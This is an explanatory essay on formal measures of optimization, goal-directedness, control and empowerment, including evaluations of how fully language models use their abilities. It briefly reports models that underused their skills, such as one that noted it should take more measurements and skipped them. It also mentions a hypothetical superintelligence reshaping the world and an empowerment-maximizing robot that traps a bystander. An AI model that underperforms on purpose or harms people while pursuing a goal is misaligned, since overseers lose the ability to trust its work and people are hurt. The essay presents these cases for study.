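The review of Flint's essay suggests that agents may differ from other optimizing systems because they can steer many different environments toward a goal without knowing in advance which one they are in, so they have to learn. A ball can't do this, and neither can a bacterium, at least not to the same extent. The reviewer thinks the difference matters for safety, because a theory of "optimization risks" that ignored learning would put AI in the same category as pandemics and runaway global warming, which call for quite different solutions.

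Bagiński rejects the rolling ball. In *Robust Constraint*, he calls Flint's definition "way too lenient" and proposes to start from constraints. Let C be a set of constraints on a system, such as "the air conditioning works and the window is shut". f(C) is the set of states that these constraints allow, τ turns a set of states into all the states that could follow one step later, and Φ rates how good a state is. The constraints robustly hold the system to level p after t steps if

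Φ(s) ≥ p for every state s in τᵗ(f(C))

Suppose the room starts within 8 degrees of 20°C. Each hour the air conditioning halves the gap, and then draughts can shift the temperature by up to 1 degree. The gap is at most 5 degrees after one hour, 3.5 after two and 2.75 after three. If p means "within 3 degrees of 20°C", the constraints succeed at t = 3. The condition has no probabilities in it, so a single possible failure breaks it. As written, it also checks only step t, although Bagiński describes it as keeping the system in the target region for that long.

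He argues that all optimization needs robustness of some kind. Someone who shapes a piece of rock may not mind if it crumbles a moment later, but the plan for shaping it still has to survive interruptions. Describing optimization in terms of constraints also avoids saying that anything has a purpose. This weakens the old objection that we can describe any behaviour as optimized for exactly what happened.

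However, the formula still includes the rolling ball. "The ball is somewhere in the valley" is a constraint, and after enough steps the ball is at the bottom whichever allowed state it started in. Bagiński suspects that the cases people worry about need a second level of constraints that act on the first. A robot that repairs the air conditioning whenever it breaks would presumably qualify because it maintains the constraint, whereas nothing maintains the shape of the valley. But his notes stop after introducing the second level, so the proposal doesn't yet exclude the ball.

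### Freezing one component

Flint's definition applies to whole systems, so it doesn't identify which part is steering. He thinks this question often has no answer. He says that asking whether a worker's liver is the part that optimizes for money is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. In the valley, though, the robot clearly contributes something that the barrier doesn't, and a good measure should show it.

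J. Bostock, another writer on the theory of agents, proposed a test that compares two versions of the same disturbance. In one, the component under suspicion can respond. In the other, the component is frozen, which means that it carries on exactly as it would have done without the disturbance. The score is

log₂( change in the variable with the component frozen / change with the component free to respond )

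Suppose it gets 10 degrees colder outside. If the heater stays at its present output, the room also cools by 10 degrees. If the thermostat can turn the heater up, the room cools by only 1 degree. The thermostat has reduced the change by a factor of 10, so it scores log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

A thick wall might also keep out 90% of the cold, but it scores zero because it does the same thing whether or not we freeze it. The valley scores zero for the same reason. The robot scores highly when a barrier appears, because the ball stays stuck if the robot is frozen. Bostock wanted to avoid imagining a world without the optimizer or choosing an action that counts as doing nothing. Freezing achieves this because the component's own undisturbed behaviour serves as the baseline.

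The analyst still has to choose which variable to measure. When the sun moves, a sunflower turns with it. If we measure the direction the flower faces, the sun's movement has a large effect when the flower can turn and none when it is frozen in place, so the score is minus infinity. If we measure the angle between the flower and the sun, the same turning gives a high score. The score also doesn't depend on what anybody wants, so a thermostat that holds a room at a lethal temperature scores as well as one that keeps it comfortable.

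Another difficulty is that a backup lowers the score of the part it backs up. Suppose the heater's extra output is proportional to how far the room has cooled, and strong enough to cancel 90% of the change. Adding a second, identical heater would raise the cancellation to about 95%. Freezing both heaters together gives a joint score of log₂ 19, or 4.2 bits. But if we freeze only one, the other still cancels 90%, so each heater's individual score is 0.9 bits. Without the other, each would score 3.3 bits.

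### Predicting behaviour from a goal

Kenton and colleagues had earlier looked for agents by changing how an environment works and checking which parts adapt. Their method gave a yes-or-no answer that depended on which variables the analyst had labelled as "mechanisms". In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) wanted a measure that comes in degrees and doesn't need such labels. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps us predict what it does.

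Their example is a mouse with a piece of cheese to its left or right, each equally likely. It can see which side the cheese is on, and it walks toward the cheese 80% of the time. To test whether it wants the cheese, we need to know how a mouse that wanted cheese would behave. It might not be perfectly competent, so they consider every level of success the mouse could have. At each level, they take the behaviour that is otherwise as random as possible, so as not to assume anything more about the mouse. For a single choice, this gives

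π_β(d | s) = exp(β·U(d, s)) / Σ exp(β·U(d′, s)), where the sum runs over all available actions d′

Here s is what the mouse sees, U(d, s) is the expected utility of action d, and β is its competence. With β = 0 the mouse chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more and more reliably. *Maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG, is how much better the best of these models predicts the actual behaviour than random guessing does:

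MEG = the maximum over β of the average of [ log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n) ]

The average is over what the mouse actually does, and n is the number of available actions. If the mouse makes several decisions, the total score is the sum of their scores.

With a utility of 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, the best model has β = ln 2, which gives the right direction a probability of 0.8. Its average log probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, so the mouse scores 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69 nats, or 1 bit, the maximum for one choice between two actions. A mouse that walks *away* from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19 nats. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because such consistent failure isn't accidental either, but they mention that the score could be made negative for behaviour that does worse than chance.

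Choosing the best β also keeps the score from depending on the unit of utility. If we set β to 1, the model would predict a perfect mouse with an average log probability of −0.13, and doubling all the utilities would improve that to −0.018. When we choose the best β instead, doubling the utilities halves it and leaves the score unchanged.

The best β is always the one that gives the model the same expected utility as the agent. So for a known goal, two agents with the same expected utility get the same score, however differently they behave. For a single choice, the score is Garrabrant's smallest sufficient disturbance, with the KL divergence reversed and random actions as the baseline.

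An agent that can't influence the goal at all scores zero. This fits the usual sense of steering, but it also means that the score depends on the agent's evidence as much as its motivation. Suppose a mouse can only smell the cheese, its nose is right 60% of the time, and it always follows the smell. The mouse scores the full 0.69 nats if the model treats the smell as the mouse's input, because following the smell is the best it can do, but only 0.02 nats if the model uses the cheese's true position as the input.

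When nobody knows what the agent wants, we can try many utility functions and take the highest score. One theorem makes this search easier. If the agent's actions affect a distant result only through some earlier state, the agent must appear at least as goal-directed toward the earlier state as toward the result. To check whether an agent has goals for next week, an observer can therefore look for signs of them in tomorrow's state.

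MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid where the agent starts in one corner and tries to reach another without falling off a cliff. Wind blows it one extra square toward the cliff 30% of the time. They took a good policy and replaced between 10% and 90% of its moves with random ones. As the share of random moves rose, the score for the true goal fell from 2.4 nats to almost zero. They also trained a neural network to find the utility function that best explained the behaviour, and its score fell from 26.1 nats to 0.09. At 10% random moves, some other goal explained the behaviour far better than the real one did.

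They next made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to four:

| Squares in the goal | Score for the true goal (nats) | Score for the best goal found (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it, so the score for the true goal mostly falls, though it rises again at the end. The other score stays high because the best route always leads to the nearest goal squares, and a goal containing only those squares explains the route better. With one goal square, the network's score should have been at least as high as the true goal's, but it was lower, so the network's search had not found the best explanation.

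### Where the measure depends on the observer

The score depends heavily on which variables we consider. Any agent that always does the same thing in the same situation is perfectly goal-directed toward its own actions, so testing whether a language model is directed toward the text it produces would be pointless. If the agent pursues a goal that we didn't think to measure, its score may be misleadingly low. Two nearly identical agents can also get very different scores if one different first move takes them to different parts of the environment. Computing the score requires running other policies in the same environment, so recordings of the agent's behaviour are not enough.

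Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. Some of their cases don't seem to count against the measure. In a maze with no cheese, every route is equally good for getting cheese, so wandering at random looks the same as trying hard. The measure gives zero here, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that zero is also the highest score available, which makes all behaviour equally goal-directed. They raise similar worries about a stone that can't move and a mouse that falls into a black hole whichever way it goes. But zero seems the right score in all these cases, because the agent's behaviour has no effect on the goal and so can't reveal whether the agent has that goal.

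Their point about precision is harder to answer. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, or any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. In a maze with one piece of cheese, all three goals predict the same moves and get the same score. An experimenter can tell some of them apart by swapping the cheese for bread, but there are always finer distinctions to test.

They also imagine two mice that watch each other. If one moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's choice depends on the other's, and the causal diagrams the measure uses don't allow such loops. Game theory can handle them, but the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of decisions. We could fix the second mouse's behaviour and treat it as part of the maze, but the score would then apply only to a mouse facing that particular rival.

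Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score shows how well a formal model fits a system. MacDermott and colleagues take a similar view. They say that MEG measures the evidence of goals that a chosen set of variables provides, and that a lack of evidence doesn't prove a lack of goals.

### Measuring goal-directedness in language models

MEG can't tell an agent that isn't trying from one that is trying and failing, unless the model of the situation already accounts for the agent's limits. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it used all its abilities:

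GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

Suppose a model has to stack two blocks into the tallest possible tower. Two random blocks would reach 15 cm on average, the model is capable of 16.8 cm, and it reaches 16.2 cm. Its score is (16.2 − 15)/(16.8 − 15), or about 0.67. A clumsy model can still score 1 if it builds the tallest tower it is capable of.

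To estimate a model's capability, the researchers tested each necessary skill separately. In the tower task, blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall, and each measurement has a random error of about 10%, which a model can reduce by measuring repeatedly. The researchers first asked each model to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 towers built by a model that made errors of the same size and always picked the two blocks with the highest estimated heights. In other tasks, models had to divide blocks into two towers of similar height, build these towers while 20% of actions went wrong at random, and do all of this without knowing the heights in advance. Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all released by early 2025, attempted each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks.

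No model clearly made full use of its abilities whenever a larger task required it to measure blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. All the models took fewer measurements when they needed the heights only to build something. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Two of its readings, 10.17 and 10.29 cm, differed by far less than the typical error of about 1 cm.

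A model's score depended on more than its performance. On the task with random failures, no model built perfect towers, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still scored very highly because they built as well as they did when building was their only job. GPT-4o was excellent when it only had to build but no better than other models in the full task, so it scored lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model and not just the task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results on the tower task, though not to the level it was capable of. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made its results worse.

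These results rest on the assumption that a model that can do each step also knows how to combine them. Everitt and colleagues checked the transcripts and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, though all of them needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. A low score may also reflect a competing goal. For example, if developers trained a model to answer briefly, taking one measurement per block serves that goal quite well.

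Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examined a model's internal representations to see whether its mistakes made sense in light of them. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, navigate to a goal square on 300 grids, ten times each. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open floors to mazes. The model's moves were optimal 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% of the time on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

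When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were toward the key. The researchers suspect the model had learned from its training data that keys matter in games. A model can therefore be highly competent at the goal it was given and still be drawn toward something else.

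The researchers then trained a *probe*, a small separate network, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. It identified about 70% of squares correctly and placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 57.9% were right on the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues take this as a sign that many of the mistakes came from an inaccurate internal picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. Some of these matches must be luck, since two of the four possible moves are often equally good on an open grid. Overall, the model's moves fit the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed one, at about 87% against 82.5%.

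The researchers used a second probe to look for the model's plans in its internal activity. Using activity recorded just after the model finished reasoning, the probe predicted the next move 66% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Using activity recorded *before* the reasoning, it predicted the next five moves about 7% of the time, against 0.1% for guessing. This shows that the activity contains information about upcoming moves, but not that the model uses it. When the researchers altered the activity to suggest a different position for the model or the goal, the model's choices changed only if they altered every layer of the network at once.

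## How much an agent could control

An agent's knowledge and its available actions both limit what it can bring about, whatever it wants. A driver may want his passenger to catch a flight, but the passenger can still miss it if the driver doesn't know where the airport is or if the steering fails.

### What an observation is worth

Somebody sets a dial at random to one of four positions, numbered 0 to 3. Its entropy is 2 bits, because finding its position takes two yes-or-no questions. A controller can turn it by any number of clicks, with 0 following 3. If he can't see the dial, turning it doesn't reduce the entropy, because all four positions are still equally likely afterwards.

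Now suppose he learns one bit, whether the dial is in the lower half (0 or 1) or the upper half (2 or 3). He turns it back two clicks if it is in the upper half and otherwise leaves it alone. The dial ends up at 0 or 1, so observing one bit has let him reduce its entropy by one bit, from 2 bits to 1.

He can't do better than this with one bit, by a theorem that Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), proved for any system and any set of actions:

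H(X) − H(X′) ≤ B + I(X; A)

X is the state before the action A, and X′ is the state after it. B is the most that any blind action can reduce entropy. I(X; A) is the *mutual information* between state and action, which is how much our uncertainty about the state falls, on average, when we learn which action the controller took. For the dial, B is 0 and the mutual information is 1 bit. If a controller looks at the dial but always turns it by the same amount, the mutual information is 0, because his action doesn't depend on what he saw.

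If the dial also has a button that sends it to 0 from any position, a controller can remove both bits of entropy without looking at the dial, so observing it first would not help. Turning the dial only rearranges the four positions, whereas the button sends them all to 0. As with Yudkowsky's switch, the entropy removed from the dial has to go somewhere else.

The proof groups the cases by the action the controller chose. Within each group he always acts the same way, so he is equivalent to a blind controller who starts with less uncertainty, and he can reduce the group's entropy by at most B. Recombining the groups cannot lower the entropy of the result. The total reduction is therefore at most B plus the uncertainty that the grouping removed, which is the mutual information.

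A controller can also waste information. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (Touchette and Lloyd, 2004) compares two kinds of sensor. Suppose a room's temperature is equally likely to be anywhere in a 16-degree range, and the controller can shift it by any amount. A thermometer that shows only which 2-degree band the temperature is in gives the controller 3 bits of information. The controller can then shift the middle of that band to its target, which leaves a 2-degree range and removes exactly 3 bits of uncertainty.

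The second thermometer has random errors. If the errors and the temperature are both normally distributed with the same variance, a reading carries half a bit of information about the temperature. A controller who corrects for the full reading gains nothing, because he replaces the room's variation with the thermometer's errors. If he corrects for half of each reading, the variance halves, which reduces the temperature's entropy by the full half bit.

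In a chaotic system, small differences grow, so B can be negative. If every difference doubles at each step, even the best blind action adds one bit of entropy per step. The controller must gather at least one bit of information per step to stop the entropy from rising. To keep a quantity within a range of 1 centimetre, the controller has to measure it to within half a centimetre.

### The best blind action from any start

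B is the best that a blind action can do from *any* initial distribution, not only the one the controller faces. *Proof Explained*, a guide to the theorem, shows why this matters with a guessing game. A computer holds a secret string of five bits, and the player types a guess. If the guess matches, the secret string becomes 00000. Otherwise, the computer replaces it with a random string other than 00000.

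Suppose the player has narrowed the secret string down to two equally likely candidates, so its entropy is 1 bit. If he guesses, he is right half the time, and the entropy rises to about 3.5 bits because a wrong guess scrambles the string. If someone tells him which candidate is correct, the entropy falls to zero. That one bit of information therefore makes the final entropy about 3.5 bits lower than the best blind guess from the same start would. The theorem still holds because B is 0 in this game. If the string is certain to be 10110 at the start, a blind player can type it and keep the entropy at zero.

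We can also use the theorem to infer that an agent has information. In a milder version of the game, a wrong guess leaves the secret string unchanged, and B is 1 bit. A player sees the first four bits and guesses that the last one is 1. If all 32 strings are equally likely, he lowers the entropy from 5 bits to 2.83. An observer who knows only those two entropies can conclude that he used at least 1.17 bits of information, though he used 4. If the observer tests him only on strings that end in 1, he always guesses correctly and removes all 4 bits of entropy, so the observer can conclude that he used at least 3 bits.

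The theorem doesn't account for which states the controller prefers, and this can make the inference useless. Suppose the dial has a button that sends it to 3, and the controller wants it at 0. To get it there in one move, he must know its exact position, which takes 2 bits of information. But pressing the button also removes 2 bits of entropy, so B is 2 and we can't conclude that he knows anything. Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the theorem from entropy to a wider class of costs, according to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021).

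### The password

John Wentworth asked how many bits of optimization an agent can gain by observing one more bit, and conjectured that the answer was one. He measured optimization by giving the agent a random goal and asking how much an onlooker could learn about the goal from the outcome. An agent that can produce any of eight outcomes on demand scores 3 bits.

His first example fitted the conjecture. Suppose a lamp has two buttons, and a coin flip determines which one turns it on and which turns it off. Someone who can't see the result gets light half the time whichever button he presses, so he has 0 bits of control. If he can see it, he can choose between light and darkness, which is 1 bit.

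But the conjecture is false. Suppose a machine lets anyone with a 50-bit password write a million-bit file, and produces a file of zeros if the password is wrong. A person who has to guess the password has a 1 in 2⁵⁰ chance of getting it right, so he has about a billionth of a bit of control. Seeing the password would raise his control to a million bits.

With a one-bit password, a guesser gets through half the time and so has about half a million bits of control on average. Seeing the password adds the other half million, and would add more if the file were longer. dr s (2023), in *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, accepts that one observed bit can unlock "arbitrarily many" bits of optimization, and asks what else the agent has to know.

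This doesn't contradict the theorem, because Touchette and Lloyd asked how far a controller can reduce the uncertainty about the final state, while Wentworth asked how many different final states the agent can choose between. Anyone can make the file's final contents certain by typing a wrong password, or by guessing and asking for zeros, but only someone who knows the password can choose what the file contains.

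The two results agree even if we measure only entropy. Suppose the file starts out random and a wrong password leaves it unchanged. Someone who knows the password can remove a million bits of entropy, while a guesser removes almost none. But B includes the case where the password is fixed in advance and an agent acting blind can use it every time, so B is a million bits. The theorem therefore allows a reduction of up to 1,000,050 bits.

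A related theorem measures what the observation contributes by comparing the agent with a copy that takes each action as often as the agent does, but without observing anything. The KL divergence of the agent's outcomes from the copy's is at most the mutual information between the agent's actions and its observations. Suppose the agent always writes the same file. The copy enters passwords at random, so it writes that file once in 2⁵⁰ tries on average, and the divergence is exactly 50 bits. Seeing the password makes the agent 2⁵⁰ times as likely to write any particular file. The million bits come from the number of files the machine will accept.

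One reader thought the example was something of a cheat, because the world doesn't generally work like a lock. If it did, short formulas would produce enormous effects, as in magic. Another commenter replied that a little knowledge often does have large effects. Someone who knows Maxwell's equations can build electronics, and someone who knows the right catalyst for making ammonia can produce large amounts of fertilizer and explosives. The first reader answered that these are facts about the laws of nature rather than about the current state of the world.

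dr s develops this distinction with a model world made of a single tape of bits. To use the password, the agent also has to know the rules that connect it to the file. Written out in full, these rules take more bits than the agent gains in control. But they are repetitive, so a short description such as "copy everything after the password" can replace a million separate instructions. Short secrets are powerful only in a world that someone, or something, has already set up to respond to them.

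### Losses along the way

Actions often reach their target through a chain of intermediate steps, and Wentworth proved that optimization can only be lost along such a chain. Let P₀ be the distribution of the agent's actions and Q₀ a reference distribution, such as random actions. Let P₁ and Q₁ be the distributions that they lead to after one step, and so on. Then

D(Pᵢ₊₁‖Qᵢ₊₁) ≤ D(Pᵢ‖Qᵢ)

A navigator sends "left" or "right" to a driver through several other people. If he always sends "left", and the reference is a coin toss, his message contains 1 bit of optimization. Each person passes on the wrong word one time in ten. After the first person, the message is "left" with probability 0.9, which leaves 0.53 bits. After the second, the probability is 0.82, which leaves 0.32 bits. Each person treats a chosen message and a random one in the same way, so passing them on can only make them harder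 to tell apart.

The result limits what a person can achieve through a narrow connection. Suppose a video game accepts 10,000 binary inputs per second and someone plays for an hour, entering 36 million bits. Any outcome the player can guarantee would then have a probability of at least 1/2^36,000,000 if the inputs were random. A reader objected that games don't press random buttons when the player walks away. If the reference is instead a null agent, one that presses nothing, the divergence can be infinite, and there is no limit.

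Another reader imagined sending a server a few lines of code that start a superintelligence, which then reshapes the world. Random typing has a small but not negligible chance of producing those lines, so sending them counts as relatively little optimization. Someone else agreed, but pointed out that the sender would need to send more bits to choose the superintelligence's goal.

The proof assumes that each step works the same way for the agent as for the reference. This fails if the agent has observed something that also affects the outcome. Suppose someone watches the coin and always presses the button that turns the lamp off. He presses each button half the time, just as random pressing would, so his presses on their own contain 0 bits of optimization. But the lamp is always off, which is 1 bit away from what random presses would produce. To restore the result, we have to start the chain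 with the press and the coin together.

### Empowerment

Even an agent that knows everything about its situation can do only what its actions allow. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), measure this by treating the world as a communication channel, with the agent's actions as the input and what it later senses as the output:

empowerment = the maximum over p(a) of I(A; S′)

Here p(a) is a probability distribution over actions, and S′ is the later state as the agent senses it. The maximum is the *channel capacity*, the most information that the actions can carry into the future. We use the distribution that achieves this maximum only to find out how much the agent's actions could affect, and we don't expect the agent to follow it.

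If nothing is random, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different results the agent can produce, as *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains. On an open grid, an agent that can move in four directions or stay put can reach five squares in one step, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits. In two steps it has 25 sequences of moves, but some of them, such as left-then-up and up-then-left, end on the same square. It can reach only 13 squares, so its two-step empowerment is log₂ 13, or 3.7 bits. From a corner it can reach only six squares in two steps, which gives it log₂ 6, or 2.6 bits.

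The amount of computation grows quickly as the sequences get longer. There are nearly 10 million sequences of ten moves, though they lead to only 221 squares. One shortcut is to keep only the sequences that contribute most to the agent's empowerment, treat each as a single move, and build longer sequences from them.

Randomness reduces empowerment. If a lamp follows its switch nine times out of ten and otherwise does the opposite, the switch carries 0.53 bits instead of 1. Channel capacity describes what is possible over many uses, when the sender can use repetition to correct errors, so 0.53 bits doesn't mean that a person can reliably get half of what he wants from a single press. For the same reason, capacity is a less natural measure of a single attempt to catch a flight. If every action leads to the same result, empowerment is zero, as *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) points out.

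*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) introduces the idea by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes even with no bottle to open, because they like to be prepared. The same preference may explain why people would rather be rich than poor and free than imprisoned. Salge and colleagues suggest that evolution may have produced animals that act as if they were maximizing their empowerment when they have no specific goal, but they consider the evidence so far inconclusive.

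Unlike achieved optimization power, empowerment doesn't depend on where the agent ends up, so the friend who picks one of eight districts by rolling a die has 3 bits of empowerment. The driver of the airport train, who can only go or stop, has 1 bit.

The agent must also be able to sense its influence. A person who presses buttons that control lamps in a distant building has no empowerment over them unless he can see the lamps. This requirement makes sense if an animal is to use empowerment to guide its own behaviour. It is less suitable for measuring an agent's effects on others, because it leaves out effects the agent doesn't sense, such as when someone unknowingly pollutes a river.

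Empowerment also depends on what the agent knows when it acts. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) distinguishes *general* empowerment, which averages over the possible states of the surroundings before calculating the capacity, from *context-dependent* empowerment, which calculates the capacity in each state and then averages. With the lamp and the hidden coin, general empowerment is 0 bits and context-dependent empowerment is 1 bit. Wentworth found the same gap between the person who can't see the coin and the person who can. His measure of optimization is also a channel capacity, but its inputs are ways of responding to observations instead of single actions.

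### Options that nobody wants

Empowerment treats all distinguishable outcomes as equally important. Someone who can switch each of twenty lamps on or off in an abandoned warehouse has 20 bits of empowerment, while a driver who can choose among eight destinations has only 3, even though hardly anyone would prefer to control the lamps.

One remedy is to count only the parts of the future that matter. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a "sensor" that selects the features the agent seeks to control. If the sensor records only the passenger's location, controlling the lamps counts for nothing. But the analyst has to decide what to include, and the measure still treats all differences between the included outcomes as equally important.

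Alex Turner, a researcher on AI alignment, proposed a measure called POWER that uses goals. Instead of counting outcomes, it asks how well the agent could do, on average, if we gave it a goal at random:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · average over goals of [ V*(s) − R(s) ]

R(s) is the reward for being in the present state. V*(s) is the highest total reward the agent can expect from now on, where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less later rewards count. We subtract R(s) because the agent can no longer change the present, and the factor in front turns the total into an average reward per step.

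Suppose a driver has to choose a district and stay there, and each district's reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With only one district available, his POWER is 1/2, the average reward. With two he can pick the better one, and the average rises to 2/3. With n districts it is n/(n+1):

| Districts within reach | Empowerment (bits) | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
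| 8 | 3 | 0.89 |
| 64 | 6 | 0.98 |

Each doubling of the number of options adds a full bit of empowerment but less and less POWER, because an agent with many options probably already has a good one. The same reasoning helps predict where an agent will go when we don't know its goals. If one road leads to one district and another leads to two, and each district is equally likely to be the best for the agent, it will need the second road two times out of three.

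POWER solves the warehouse problem only if we choose the goals well. If the goals concern only the passenger's location, the twenty lamps add no POWER. If we instead give every combination of lamps its own random reward, the person in the warehouse can nearly always find a combination worth almost 1, so he has more POWER than the driver. The analyst still has to decide what matters, now by choosing how likely each goal is, but that choice is at least explicit and can reflect what people want.

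### Control in the presence of others

An agent's control can depend on what other agents do. In many hallways, a switch at each end controls the same lamp, and pressing either one changes it. The person at one end has 1 bit of control if the person at the other end leaves their switch alone, and none if that person keeps pressing at random. When neither is pressing, each has 1 bit of control, but together they have 1 bit, not 2, because the lamp can only be on or off.

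*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) therefore calculates a person's empowerment for a given policy of the robot acting alongside them, treating the robot's behaviour as part of the environment. The person can respond to events as they happen instead of fixing every action in advance, which matters when they can't predict what the robot will do but can see what it does. Empowerment is measured in bits for the whole period, so we can compare it with log₂ N, the number of bits needed to pick one of N goals.

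The hallway lamp shows how much the robot's policy can matter. Suppose the person sets the lamp once, and the robot then acts without the person seeing it:

| What the robot does | The person's empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|
| Leaves the lamp alone | 1 |
| Always reverses the person's choice | 1 |
| Reverses it one time in ten, at random | 0.53 |
| Reverses it half the time, at random | 0 |
| Always turns the lamp off | 0 |

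A robot that always does the opposite of what a person asks takes away none of his control, since he can ask for the opposite of what he wants. A robot that always turns the lamp off takes away all his control over it, even if he wants darkness, because the lamp would be off whatever he chose.

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) estimates an AI agent's empowerment from written records of its interactions. The paper treats the language model and its prompt, which can include memories and earlier reasoning, as a single policy, so two agents built on the same model can have different empowerment. Researchers can also calculate empowerment for particular states and actions to see where in a task the agent's choices make the most difference.

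This *effective* empowerment is the average mutual information over the states that the agent encounters under its own policy. Channel capacity is calculated using the choice of actions that would carry the most information, so effective empowerment can't be higher than the capacity in those states. The argument for using it to measure ability is that an agent with more influence over what happens next will earn more reward on average, if all rewards are equally likely.

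But an agent's behaviour can fail to show what options it has. Suppose a driver knows the city perfectly and always takes the best turn toward the airport. Once we know which junction he is at, his turn gives us no further information, so the mutual information is zero. A driver who turns at random scores higher because his choices vary and make a visible difference. A low score may mean that the agent has little control, or that it has plenty and always uses it the same way.

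An assistant could use the same mathematics to help people without knowing their goals, by choosing the policy that gives them the most empowerment. This is riskier when more than one person is affected. Suppose a robot looks after Ann, who is standing on an open grid with a crate to her left. She can reach four squares in one step, including her own, so she has 2 bits. If the robot moves the crate, she can reach five squares and has 2.3 bits. But the only free space for the crate is in the doorway of the cupboard where Ben is standing. Ben can currently stay or leave, so he has 1 bit. With the crate in the doorway he can only stay, so he has 0 bits. A robot that maximizes Ann's empowerment will still move the crate, because doing so gives her another third of a bit.

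If the robot maximized the sum instead, it would leave the crate where it was, because moving it would lower the total from 3 bits to 2.3. But if Ann were also shut in, and only the crate stood between her and an open grid, moving it would raise her from 0 bits to 2.3. The total would rise from 1 bit to 2.3, so the robot would trap Ben to free her. In that case, a robot that maximized the smaller of the two numbers would have no preference, since one person has 0 bits either way.

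## Whether the outcome depended on one agent

An agent can have plenty of control over an outcome and still make no difference to it. The simplest way to find out how much difference it made is to compare the value V of the world with the agent to the value of the world without it:

contribution = V(with the agent) − V(without the agent)

### Four ways to take someone away

The second term depends on what takes the agent's place. Suppose a goalkeeper faces ten shots in a match and stops seven. V is minus the number of goals his team concedes, so V with the keeper is −3.

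| What replaces the keeper | Shots stopped | Goals the keeper prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the goal is empty | 0 | 7 |
| A default action: he stands still in the middle | 3 | 4 |
| A random policy: he dives in a random direction each time | 2 | 5 |
| The next candidate: the substitute keeper plays | 6 | 1 |

Which of these figures to use depends on the decision. A coach thinking of sending the keeper upfield for a last-minute corner should compare him with an empty goal. A club deciding how much to pay him should compare him with the substitute, as baseball statisticians do when they calculate a player's "wins above replacement". Comparing him with a random policy gives him more credit than comparing him with a keeper who stands still, but part of that credit is only for not diving away from shots that come straight at him.

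We also have to decide how everyone else would react. We get 7 for the keeper's contribution by assuming that the defenders would play as if he were still there. If the goal were empty, they would probably drop back to the goal line, and if they blocked four of the ten shots, his contribution would fall to 3.

### Bottle caps and livers

This comparison also suggests a definition of optimization. A system would count as optimizing something if there is much more of it than there would be if the system didn't exist or did something random. In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, Daniel Filan argues that definitions of this type, among which he includes Yudkowsky's, are too broad.

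Filan's first example is a bottle cap, which he credits to Demski. Without the cap, the water would evaporate or spill, so the definition implies that the cap is optimizing for water in the bottle. But a cap is just a rigid object, made by someone who wanted the water to stay in. Filan doesn't find this example very compelling, because Yudkowsky also requires that a goal give the simplest description of a system, and "a rigid object of this shape" is simpler than a description of the cap's goal. But he is uneasy about relying on that requirement, because a system can fall short of its goal in complicated ways that anyone could predict from its source code, and it should surely still count as an optimizer.

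His second example is his own liver, which is much harder to describe. Without it he would die and earn nothing, and given how the rest of his body works, it is hard to think of anything else it could do that would make him much richer. So by this definition the liver is an excellent optimizer of his bank balance, which seems wrong.

Readers suggested several repairs. One thought the test might show that something is downstream of an optimizer, since a manufacturer designed the cap and evolution shaped the liver. Filan replied that the earth's crust would then be downstream of an optimizer for the number of Holiday Inns, because there would be no hotels without it. The reader then added that the optimizer must also be among the causes of the thing, which rules out the crust. Another reader pointed out that the liver affects its owner's income only through his health, so we should call it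 a health optimizer. Its effects on health, though, also pass through the chemistry of the blood. Unless we penalize complicated descriptions, we have to say that everything optimizes for its own exact physical effects. But a description that is complicated for most people may be simple for a doctor.

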